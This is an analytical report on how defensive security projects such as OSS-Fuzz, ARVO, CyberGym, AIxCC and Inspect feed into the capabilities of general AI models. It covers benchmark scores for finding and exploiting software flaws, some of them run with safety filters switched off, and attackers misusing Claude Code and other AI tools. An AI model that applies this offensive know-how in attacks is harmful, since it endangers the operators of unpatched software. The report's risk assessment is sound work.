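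Some researchers have moved the other way, leaving frontier labs for independent safety research. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) names two of them, Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic, and Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton says he plans to move to METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, and hopes to show that outsiders can check the companies' work.

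These moves show that an outside organisation can recruit from the labs when it offers work that people think is important. They are weaker evidence of absorption. Benton worked on safety, so the departure will make Anthropic's models less capable only to the extent that this work also improved their capabilities. Hiring an engineer who trains the models would have a much larger effect.

### Replacement and influence inside the labs

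A lab that loses an engineer can hire another. In the year to August 2025, two engineers joined Meta for every one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). A company growing that fast will fill most vacancies, though the replacements may be less skilled. Experienced engineers are harder to replace. Lehr (2024) recalls that large technology companies once agreed not to poach one another's engineers, to keep pay low. They would have had little reason to do this if equally good engineers had been easy to find.

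Replacement is also central to an older argument about whether people who worry about AI's dangers should work at the labs. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues they should not. Ellen says that safety research helps the labs turn models into products, that managers can reassign researchers to other work, and that a reputation for safety helps the labs recruit. A commenter replies that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, someone a little less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it. The commenter thinks even a job making models more capable is probably worth taking, because the work would get done anyway and a worried engineer may change colleagues' minds.

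If the commenter is right about replacement, keeping an engineer out of a lab does little to slow the lab. Replacement also limits spillovers, because a lab that hires someone trained by a defensive project gains only the difference between that person and the next-best candidate. Replacement therefore reduces both a and b, but it reduces b less if the project taught a skill that few other candidates have. AIxCC taught a rare skill to people who mostly didn't work at labs, so replacement makes a net spillover more likely for a project like it.

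The formula leaves out influence, which could matter more than an engineer's output. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that working at a lab, even outside safety, can be the best step for some people. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside their own companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A defensive project that hired such people away would remove some of the internal pressure on those companies. Benton describes former colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but also fear taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

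Few engineers have much influence over what a lab does, so a funder can reasonably ignore that influence for most hires. The exceptions are likely to be senior people, for whom absorption is also greatest. Hiring a respected critic from a lab's main training team could slow the lab's work but also weaken the case for caution inside the lab.

### How AI changes the value of each move

As AI takes over more of the labs' engineering, each additional human engineer may matter less to them. This would reduce both absorption and spillovers, but spillovers more, because they come later. The invented graduate's defensive job reduces lab work in the first two years and increases it in the next four. If automation cut the value of the later work by about 90%, the two effects would cancel out.

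There is little sign yet of such a steep fall. SignalFire (2026) found that hiring by technology companies had stalled at 75% of its pre-pandemic level, but that AI coding tools had not caused the heavy loss of engineering jobs that many people had feared. These findings cover the whole technology industry, so they are weak evidence about the few people who decide how a lab trains its models. Automation could make those people more valuable, because each would direct more work. Team Atlanta's former members at Microsoft, who help design the tasks a model trains on, may be in this group. For people like them, the later years could be worth more than the formula's fixed weights suggest, which would make the spillover larger.

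## How bug records collected for defence became training data for general models

Any number of developers can train models on the same published data, whereas an engineer can work for only one frontier lab at a time. The best-documented case begins with OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds flaws in open-source software so that developers can fix them. Two university projects, ARVO and CyberGym, put its records into a form that suits AI agents, partly with US government money. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi later trained its newest general model partly on flaws from OSS-Fuzz's records, according to its paper *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

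### From crash reports to working copies of old software

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 and uses it to run fuzzers continuously on more than 1,000 projects. It builds each project with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory and report the type and location of the error. The project's developers receive this report and the input that caused the crash. OSS-Fuzz then retests the project, usually once a day, until the crash stops. By August 2025, the service had helped developers fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026).

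The by-product is an archive of real flaws, each with an input that proves it exists. Xiaomi says the archive holds tens of thousands of confirmed flaws and that no other kind of security task has as many examples. Mei and colleagues applied stricter conditions, counting only security flaws with a reliable crash and a confirmed repair. They found 10,440 such records, of which 1,519 turned out to be wrong.

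An AI agent can't do much with a bug record unless it can also run the faulty program, and old software is hard to rebuild. ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, depends on 15 components. Today's versions of those components may not work with ImageMagick's code from several years ago, and some old download addresses no longer exist. Mei and colleagues tried Google's own reproduction tool on 100 randomly chosen flaws, and it worked for 37.

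Their system, ARVO, reproduced 81 of the same 100 flaws. It installs each component as it was at the time, replaces dead download addresses, and then confirms that the recorded input crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. Across the whole archive, ARVO had reproduced 6,138 of 8,921 flaws in 311 projects, or 69%. The researchers say this rate is lower than in the sample mainly because many rebuilds had not finished. Anyone can download a working copy of the faulty or repaired program and start it with one command.

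Mei and colleagues, mostly at universities in the United States and Australia, built ARVO for research on finding and repairing flaws. The US National Science Foundation, DARPA, the Department of Defense, the Office of Naval Research and the Australian Research Council funded them, and one of them held a Google research award. Several AIxCC teams tested their systems on ARVO. The researchers also suggested using ARVO's pairs of flaws and repairs to train machine-learning systems, so the funders could have foreseen that use.

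### From working software to tasks for AI agents

ARVO supplied faulty software but no tasks. *CyberGym* (2026), by Wang, Shi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, added tasks based on 1,507 flaws in 188 projects. Of these flaws, 1,368 came from ARVO and 139 newer ones came from OSS-Fuzz. For each flaw, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn the developers' note about the repair into a short description. An agent receives this description and the program's code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The typical project has more than 1,000 files and almost 400,000 lines of code.

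The check runs the agent's input on the faulty and repaired versions of the program, and the input must crash only the faulty one. As with the AIxCC challenges, a developer can also use this check as a training reward.

The National Science Foundation paid for part of this work, which aimed to measure what AI agents can do. Anthropic and the developers of Kimi and GLM, two Chinese model families, have reported CyberGym results in documents released with new models. The task has both defensive and offensive uses. Developers who receive a bug report without a working input need to reproduce the flaw to confirm it, and Wang and colleagues cite a finding that this takes human experts about five hours. But attackers also study newly published fixes to work out how to attack people who have not installed them. The easiest version of CyberGym, which includes the fix, imitates that situation.

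### How Xiaomi used the records

MiMo-V2.6, which Xiaomi released in October 2026, is a general model that handles text, images, video and sound. The larger version, Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters (numbers set during training), of which 42 billion are active at a time. The smaller one, Flash, has 310 billion, with 15 billion active. After main training, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

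Programming made up 68% of the reinforcement learning tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, security 4% and following long contexts 3%. Each training step used 1,568 tasks, and the model attempted each one 16 times, so a step included about 63 security tasks and 1,000 attempts at them. If security tasks cost as much as the average task, Xiaomi spent roughly $100,000 of Pro's budget on them, not counting the cost of preparing them.

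In the security tasks, as in CyberGym, the model receives a project and a description of a known flaw, and has to build an input that triggers the flaw. Xiaomi calls this a "foundational offensive-security skill" because developing a full attack builds on it. To determine the reward, Xiaomi compares the crash with the one in OSS-Fuzz's original report, and the attempt succeeds if the type of error and the place in the code both match. This check takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same crash.

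Xiaomi appears to have drawn training data for MiMo-V2.6 directly from Google's OSS-Fuzz archive. The company says it fetched the source code for each flaw and built the program itself, and it discusses CyberGym mainly to explain what it did differently. For example, it considered many of CyberGym's descriptions too vague and wrote its own from the crash reports. ARVO and CyberGym may have served only as examples to improve on.

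The company then published about 7,000 training tasks with their automatic checks: 3,000 in programming, 2,000 in web development, 1,000 in office-style knowledge work and 1,000 in triggering known software flaws. It also released its training software and a small model to start from. Other developers can now train models on security tasks without rebuilding any old software.

### Whether the security tasks made the model more dangerous

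MiMo-V2.6 scores much higher than its predecessor on every security test that Xiaomi reports. The table gives the scores in per cent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Cyber Bench (Xiaomi's own test) | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | Not given |
| SEC Bench Pro (triggering complex flaws) | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
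| ExploitBench (progress towards an attack) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym (complete attacks) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

These gains don't show what the security tasks contributed, because the model improved at almost everything. Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 19.0% to 71.9% between the two generations. It had already reached 58.4% when reinforcement learning began, so most of the improvement came from earlier training. Most of the improvement in the security scores could have come from earlier training too. The predecessor also scored exactly zero on Xiaomi's own test despite solving 40% of CyberGym, which may partly reflect a problem with the format of its answers.

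To isolate the effect, Xiaomi would have to train the same model with and without the 4% of security tasks, and it reports no such experiment. The closest experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, which originally scored 5.7% on a small version of Xiaomi's security test. Its score rose to 31.3% after training on examples that MiMo had produced in several fields, then to 47.0% after reinforcement learning on security tasks alone.

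That last gain of almost 16 points is good evidence that a model gets better at triggering flaws when it practises doing it. But the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks. Xiaomi did not report whether the security training also improved the small model's programming or its ability to carry out attacks, or whether programming practice alone would have raised the security score.

The two large models, Flash and Pro, both had security tasks in their training. Flash scores slightly higher than Pro on CyberGym, with 95.1% against 94.0%, but completes only a third as many of ExploitGym's attacks. A model can therefore be excellent at triggering known flaws and still seldom be able to turn one into an attack. Turning flaws into attacks seems to depend more on the model's general strength. The security tasks may add more to the attack skills of a strong general model than to those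 of a weak one.

### Why CyberGym scores are hard to compare

The best reported CyberGym score rose from 11.9% in mid-2025 to 95.1% in October 2026. The earlier figure comes from the first version of the benchmark's paper, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | Model | Score | What counted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | The target flaw | All |
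| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.2% | A crash that remains after the repair | All |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | The target flaw | All |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 22.0% | The target flaw | Sample of 300 |
| Xiaomi, 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 40.0% | Xiaomi's corrected version | Not given |
| Xiaomi, 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 94.0% | Xiaomi's corrected version | Not given |

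The 2025 paper counted an attempt as successful if the agent triggered the target flaw or caused a crash that still happened after the repair, which points to a different flaw or an incomplete repair. By that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 14.1%. The 2026 version counts only the target flaw. Scores also depend on which attempts an evaluator counts, since an agent can try many inputs and see the results. The 2025 paper describes judging the final input. Accepting any successful input along the way would tend to raise scores, and Xiaomi does not specify which rule it followed.

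Xiaomi also considered some of CyberGym's tasks faulty and corrected them with the method it had developed for training. This was probably an improvement, because the original check can reject a correct answer when the official repair was incomplete. But it raises Xiaomi's scores for reasons unrelated to skill. If Xiaomi also gave its models the more exact descriptions and the runnable programs it used in training, that made the test easier. The software flaws in CyberGym come from the same archive as Xiaomi's training tasks, and Xiaomi does not describe removing the overlap. Some of the 94% may therefore come from flaws the model had already practised on.

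Rising scores at other companies are even weaker evidence about training data. A lab that reports a CyberGym result has used the benchmark as a test, and better programming skills alone could raise the score. Wang and colleagues checked whether models did better on flaws made public before their training data ended than on flaws disclosed later, and found no significant difference for any of the four models they examined. Having read about the flaws therefore probably doesn't explain the 2025 models' scores. The check can't show whether a later model was trained on similar tasks.

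One CyberGym result does suggest that security-specific practice matters. Three models that developers had specialised in ordinary software repair each solved 2% or less of the tasks. But these models were small, and much larger general models did better without any known security training.

### Other uses of the same records

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) went further and tested whether agents can turn a known flaw into an attack that runs code without permission. Of its 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs, and most of the flaws in those programs come from OSS-Fuzz by way of CyberGym. The other tasks concern the Linux kernel and the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. University researchers designed the benchmark, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped with access to models.

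Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 157 attacks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 120, with standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit per task. When the researchers switched the defences back on for those tasks, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. These runs had no safety filters. OpenAI's usual filters blocked every attempt GPT-5.5 made with the standard instructions.

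ExploitGym depends on the earlier projects more clearly than MiMo-V2.6 does, because it reuses CyberGym's working copies of faulty software. It is meant to measure attack skills, but a developer could also train a model on its tasks, much as Xiaomi did with flaws from OSS-Fuzz.

In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) instead trained models for defence. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and universities in France and Maryland, used OSS-Fuzz's instructions for building each project but not its bug records. They had AI agents insert new flaws into working software, and kept a flaw only if the project still passed its ordinary tests and some input triggered the flaw only in the altered version. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 flaws in 80 projects met these conditions.

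Lbath and colleagues then recorded stronger "teacher" models repairing the flaws and trained three sizes of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, on the successful repairs. The Gemma models improved at repairing real flaws in all six combinations of model and teacher, by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points. A model with 31 billion parameters gained the most, rising from 58.0% to 72.7%, close to its teacher's 74.0%. The models also improved at repairing software in three programming languages absent from the training data, though in one case by only 0.2 points.

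This project and MiMo-V2.6 both built on the setup Google created for OSS-Fuzz, but one rewarded triggering flaws and the other selected examples of repairing them.

### What developers could have built without the published data

The important comparison for a funder is between what each project did for defenders and how soon AI developers would have had equivalent data without it.

| Project | Known gain for defenders | What a developer would have to replace |
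|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Over 10,000 flaws fixed | Years of testing on over 1,000 projects |
| ARVO | Over 300 unfixed flaws reported | A method for rebuilding old software |
| CyberGym | 34 new flaws found, 10 of them fixed so far; 18 incomplete repairs found | Descriptions and a scoring rule |

CyberGym's contribution would have been the easiest to replace. A language model wrote its descriptions, and Xiaomi later produced its own descriptions and scoring rule. ARVO solved a harder problem. Earlier researchers had spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws by hand, and at that rate ARVO's 6,138 would have taken about 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work. ARVO's latest complete rebuild took about four weeks on one large server. Without ARVO, a lab would have needed to invent a similar method, but a company with many engineers could manage that, as Xiaomi's ability to build its own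 tasks suggests. Coding agents have since made it easier. ARVO and CyberGym probably brought such training forward by a few months at most, and perhaps not at all in Xiaomi's case.

The OSS-Fuzz archive is harder to replace. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to expose a flaw in OSS-Fuzz projects, so a company starting from nothing would have had to wait or pay for far more computing. CyberForge shows that developers can now make artificial flaws instead, but its method still relies on OSS-Fuzz's build instructions and produced only about a sixth as many flaws as ARVO has. Google, itself a frontier lab, would have had the records without publishing them, so publication mattered most to its competitors and to university researchers.

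The archive gave developers a shorter head start than its age implies. Reinforcement learning works only when a model sometimes succeeds, and Xiaomi discarded tasks on which all 16 attempts failed or all succeeded. For most of the years since 2016, no language model could have solved enough of these tasks to learn from them. The head start is therefore the time developers would have needed to assemble the data once their models were ready, around 2025. Nobody has published an estimate, but from the evidence above I would guess that the archive saved them about a year.

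Most of the defensive benefit came from OSS-Fuzz sending its findings straight to the developers who could fix them. They would have repaired most of the 10,000 flaws even if the archive had never been published. Publication mainly helped research, including the work on automatic repair that ARVO's funders wanted. It also created some direct risk. OSS-Fuzz once marked a memory flaw in libheif, an image library, as fixed after its developers had only edited a text file. They didn't fix the flaw until almost two years later, and in the meantime attackers could use the record to find an input that triggered it. ARVO exposed this mistake and at least 300 flaws that remained unfixed, and Google has since adopted its reproduction tool.

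For ARVO's funders, then, the grant looks worthwhile: it corrected a public archive that was already helping attackers, and the largest known user of the data for training general models seems to have managed without it. The case for OSS-Fuzz is stronger still, since over 10,000 repairs outweigh a 4% share of one model's training tasks. The balance is less clear for a new project whose main output is a set of ready-made tasks with few repairs to show for it. (Limits on releasing data come up under grant terms.)

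### Biological data

Biology has no equally well-documented chain, but some of the same steps occur there. Public health laboratories deposit virus genomes in open databases to help others follow outbreaks and develop vaccines, and developers of biological AI models train on such databases. When the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025, it left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data because it worried about misuse. Its developers evidently thought that data collected for protection could add to dangerous capabilities.

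Evo 2, however, is a specialised model. A model can learn patterns from virus genomes, but genomes are not tasks with an automatic check, so it cannot practise on them and receive a reliable reward as it can with OSS-Fuzz's records. Laboratory measurements come closer to providing such a reward. A dataset of how thousands of mutations affect a virus's ability to escape antibodies can help vaccine designers, and a developer could also use it to score a model's predictions. But it covers only mutations that someone has tested, so the reward is much narrower than one from running a program.

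## What happens to defensive software once it is published

Anyone, including an attacker, can run open defensive software as soon as it is published, whereas a developer has to train a model on bug records to gain from them. Model developers can also copy the software's design, build products on it or train on its code. An attacker's use of the software counts as dual use rather than indirect spillover, but a funder who pays for an open release has to weigh both.

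### How a harness adds capability, and why the gain may fade

Most of what the AIxCC teams published was harness. A harness can improve results without a better model because flaws are hard to find but findings are easy to check. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of producing an input that crashes a given program. A harness that makes 20 independent attempts, runs every input and keeps what works would succeed 88% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A better model that succeeds 80% of the time on its own could gain at most 20 percentage points from the same harness. A harness therefore helps less on tasks that models learn to do alone, although it may bring harder tasks within reach.

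Narrow instructions also help agents find bugs. In Microsoft's interview, Taesoo Kim says that an agent told to look for every kind of bug gets distracted, so each specialised agent in MDASH looks for one kind. Even so, a general agent catches more than half of the bugs MDASH finds, mostly shallow ones.

The MDASH harness scored 95.95% on CyberGym in July 2026, running Microsoft's small security model together with GPT-5.4. The four other models in Suleyman and Gallot's chart scored between 83.2% and 85.6%. The gap reflects both the harness and the models, one of which Microsoft had built for this work. By October, Xiaomi had reported 95.1% for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, though on its own corrected version of the test. If the scores are roughly comparable, a general model caught up with the harness in about three months.

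The AIxCC results also suggest that specialised harnesses add little to simple repairs. For each of the 63 planted flaws, Zhang and colleagues gave two agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an input that triggered it. The general-purpose Claude Code correctly repaired 33 flaws, and a simple agent designed for patching repaired 31. The finalists' systems repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could, but missed nine that at least one agent repaired. Zhang and colleagues blame those nine misses mostly on practical failures, such as systems that stopped working partway through. They conclude that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

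### The seven systems after the competition

When the first four systems came out, DARPA's director said the agency was "immediately making these tools available for cyber defenders". DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* scheduled the other three to follow within 16 days.

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined all seven systems more than half a year later and found them largely unusable outside their original teams. The teams had built them for the competition's cloud service, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Three teams had published versions that ran on one machine, and a fourth had published instructions for running its system that way. On maintenance, Chin (2026), in slides also titled *OSS-CRS*, lists two of the seven systems as active, three as showing no activity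 and two as archived.

Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS to solve this problem. It is a common platform that runs the systems' components on an ordinary server and lets them share findings. It works with any project in OSS-Fuzz's format. Users can edit a settings file to cap spending and switch models, including to ones they host themselves.

Moving three of Atlantis's bug-finding components to the platform took between one and just over four person-days each, with little change to the core methods. Members of Team Atlanta took part, so someone new to the code would have needed longer. Still, the broken cloud setup was probably a bigger obstacle for a busy volunteer than for a skilled attacker with a few weeks to spare.

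In the first test, the researchers ran Atlantis on eight projects, for up to 24 hours and with $50 of model credits per run, and it found ten previously unknown flaws. If each project took one run, the models cost at most $400, or $40 a flaw, excluding the server and human review. Chin and colleagues warn that a system without a spending cap can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

In April 2026 the Linux Foundation's OpenSSF took on OSS-CRS as a project. Diecks (2026) reported in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that Team Atlanta had by then used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. By August, Chin and colleagues had moved components from every finalist's system to the platform. In their August summary, they list seven new flaws in six projects, one of them of high severity. Their original count was ten flaws in eight projects, three of them of high severity.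 They do not explain the change, but six of the ten were awaiting a first response in March, so maintainers may have rejected some of them.

The teams also kept using their own systems, and the $1.4 million fund offered them up to $10,000 per project for putting those systems to real use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and that DARPA had paid out $830,000. That is $10,000 per vulnerability, far more than the computing cost, but the money also covered the work of dealing with maintainers.

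### Adoption by maintainers and infrastructure companies

Finding flaws has become easier much faster than repairing them has. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine to roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

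The companies running the strongest models have a similar backlog. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), six months of scanning produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings from MDASH to 99 checked reports for six projects.

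AIxCC's emphasis on patching should help with this, but the patches still need review. Diecks says the OSS-CRS team examined 630 AI-written patches and found that 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Combining several systems and choosing the most promising patch reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

Infrastructure companies, the intended beneficiaries, have been slow to adopt the systems. Theori, which now sells its system, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. Some companies did not understand how the tools would fit in, and others could not get permission to use them. The biggest success so far is Trail of Bits' work with the US health department on medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build a new system for that work because the devices' source code was not available. Many infrastructure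 companies still benefit indirectly, since their products contain open-source software that the teams have repaired.

### Misuse and reuse of the AIxCC systems

There appears to be no public report of an attacker using any of the seven systems or OSS-CRS. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a former US homeland security official who raises the possibility but gives no example.

A lack of reported misuse is weak evidence of safety, because misuse would be hard to detect. An attacker can run a flaw-finding program on a private server against a copy of public source code. If an attack follows, investigators may identify the flaw but have no way to tell which program found it. If the program relies on a commercial AI model, the company that provides the model might notice the misuse, but an attacker can avoid this by using a self-hosted model.

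Attackers also gain less from these systems than a list of flaws might suggest. The systems mostly produce crashes rather than working attacks. OSS-CRS needs a project's source code and at least one small test program that feeds inputs to the project's code, so it works best on software that Google's fuzzers and many researchers already examine. Torvalds' complaint about duplicates suggests that defenders soon find many of the same flaws. The danger is greater in neglected projects, where a known flaw may go unfixed for months.

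Reuse by model developers is better documented, but the evidence is mainly of people applying what they learned. Kim's group took its lessons from AIxCC to Microsoft and helped train MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reports that Anthropic cited AIxCC as a possible "inflection point" for AI in cybersecurity, and the company assigned researchers to improve Claude's ability to find and patch flaws before releasing Sonnet 4.5. Neither account mentions the use of AIxCC code or data.

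A developer could have trained on the published code without outsiders knowing, since labs rarely list the public code in their training data. The records of how the systems behaved might be more valuable, because they could show a model how to work through a long search. DARPA planned to release them in October 2025, but Zhang and colleagues were still waiting for the public release in early 2026. They describe the records as incomplete and out of order, because teams uploaded only some of their logs. The competition's tasks are easier to reuse, and Team Atlanta has put many of them into CRSBench, a test suite for bug-finding systems.

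### Cobalt Strike

Misuse is easier to measure when a tool leaves traces on the victim's network. Cobalt Strike lets testers imitate an intruder who has already broken in. The security engineer Raphael Mudge released it in 2012, and Fortra now sells it. Fortra vets its customers, but criminals use cracked copies. A small program on the infected computer receives commands from a control server, and investigators can look for both the program and the server.

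By 2020, attackers commonly used copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of it rose by 161% between 2019 and 2020. Cisco Talos, which investigates break-ins, found Cobalt Strike in 66% of the ransomware attacks it handled in one quarter of 2020. Recorded Future, which tracks attackers' servers, counted 1,441 Cobalt Strike control servers that year, or 13.5% of all the control servers it identified, although some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

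In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a health-sector security group, obtained a US court order to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike, partly on copyright grounds. Microsoft had linked ransomware associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 an international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 IP addresses to internet companies in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that it was observing 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier.

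That is a large drop, even allowing for Fortra's interest in reporting one, but it measures copies of only one program. Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that some attackers were adopting Sliver, a free open-source program with similar uses. The campaign also depended on a copyright owner and on control servers that investigators could find. A funder who releases a flaw-finder as open source could rely on neither, because the licence allows anyone to copy the program and it need not contact a victim.

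### AI testing tools in attacks

Attackers have begun using AI-based testing tools as well. HexStrike AI, a free harness that connects general models to more than 150 security tools, attracted attention in August 2025. Within weeks, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were claiming to use it against newly disclosed flaws, though they may have been boasting.

The evidence is better for two later cases. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. The group built its own harness, largely around ordinary open-source security testing tools. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries.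 Team Cymru, which monitors internet traffic, then found CyberStrikeAI, an open-source AI testing tool, on a server connected with the campaign. It saw the tool at 21 IP addresses over about five weeks, far fewer than Cobalt Strike had at its peak.

These cases suggest that published AI harnesses matter most to less skilled attackers, since a capable group can assemble its own. In both later cases, the attackers also depended on general-purpose models, so it is hard to tell how much the published tools added.

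### The dispute over publishing security tools

Security professionals have long disagreed about whether to publish tools that imitate attackers. Critics say free tools save attackers months of development and let less skilled people carry out serious attacks. Supporters reply that capable attackers would write their own, and that defenders need realistic tools to train staff and test their alarms. A widely used tool also becomes easier to recognise. In 2022 Google collected 34 versions of Cobalt Strike and published 165 rules for detecting it.

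In 2020, Paul Litvak, then at the security company Intezer, searched for 129 open-source offensive tools in malware and reports of attacks. Attackers had widely adopted code that was easy to reuse, but seldom used tools that required deeper understanding. This weakens the claim that publication makes no difference because attackers would build everything themselves, since they probably wouldn't have borrowed so much code if it saved them no work. Litvak suggested that developers could make their tools harder to reuse in malware, or include unusual values that help defenders spot them.

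The benefits also depend on defenders having time to use the tools. A large bank can run simulated attacks and install detection rules every week, but a small clinic may do neither, and criminals can use the same tools against it.

The argument about detection rules mostly fails for the AIxCC systems, because software that finds flaws leaves nothing on the victim's network for a rule to detect. Defenders benefit by repairing the flaws it finds. Open release therefore probably favours defenders where maintainers can keep up with reports, and is riskier where they cannot. The evidence so far favours release, since the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities and there are no known attacks using their systems. But the finalists found those vulnerabilities themselves, and DARPA could have paid for that work without publishing the systems.

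### Inspect and the use of evaluation software by frontier labs

Attackers have little use for evaluation software, so the main concern is whether it helps labs build better models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, released its toolkit Inspect in May 2024. Each Inspect test has a set of problems, a procedure for running the model on them and a scorer that grades the results. AISI says more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made tests.

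Anthropic's use of Inspect is the best documented. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the company built Petri, which looks for behaviour such as deception, on Inspect and used it to evaluate Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), an annotated talk by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, lists Anthropic, DeepMind and "Grok" (presumably xAI, the maker of Grok) among its adopters but does not describe how each lab uses it. AISI names the safety organisations Apollo Research and METR as users. It has also said that frontier labs contributed code, but did not identify them.

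All of this documented use is testing. Allaire told Husain's class that Inspect's users focus on evaluation and that he did not want to steer them towards using its agent tools for anything else. *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI*, a tutorial from the open-model host Hugging Face, separates training from testing. A developer trains the model with other software, OpenEnv, and uses Inspect to score it before and after.

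The separation between evaluation and training is thin, though. The same tutorial suggests that Inspect's scorer can use the training environment's reward directly. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, makes the broader point that much of the logic for evaluating a model is also used to train it. A lab could therefore turn many of Inspect's tests into training tasks by adding the step that updates the model. No public account shows a lab doing so, but labs seldom describe their training software in enough detail to rule it out.

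Testing can also improve a model indirectly, by helping developers choose between training methods. How much Inspect adds depends on what a lab would otherwise have used. Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial, saying that some features would have taken it months to build. A frontier lab has far more engineers and needs evaluation software for every model it trains, so it would have built or bought something similar anyway. Inspect probably saves outside evaluators more work than it saves the labs. The ready-made tests deserve more caution than the toolkit, especially those with difficult tasks and reliable automatic scoring, because these take more effort to replace and are the easiest to train on.

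## Defenders as customers and advertisements for general models

A defensive project that runs on a lab's model can benefit the lab even if the project publishes nothing. Its payments help fund the lab's next model, and any success shows investors, rivals and other customers what general models can do. By contrast, the lab has to collect and adapt the project's code or data before it gains from them.

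### How one group's purchases improve a shared technology

Economists call a technology "general purpose" when many industries use and adapt it, as they did the steam engine and the computer chip. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1992, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg modelled how such technologies improve. In their model, one industry makes the shared technology, and many "application sectors" build their own products on it. In the case of AI, the shared technology is a general model, and software defence is one of many application sectors.

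Let z be the quality of the general model, T the quality of the tools that a sector builds on it, and V(z, T) the value that the sector gets from the two together. The core assumption is:

∂²V/∂z∂T ≥ 0

A better general model gives the sector more reason to improve its tools, and better tools let the sector gain more from a better model. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this innovational complementarity.

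The maker of the general model responds to what the sectors buy. In simplified form, its profit is:

profit = (w − c) × (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) − C(z)

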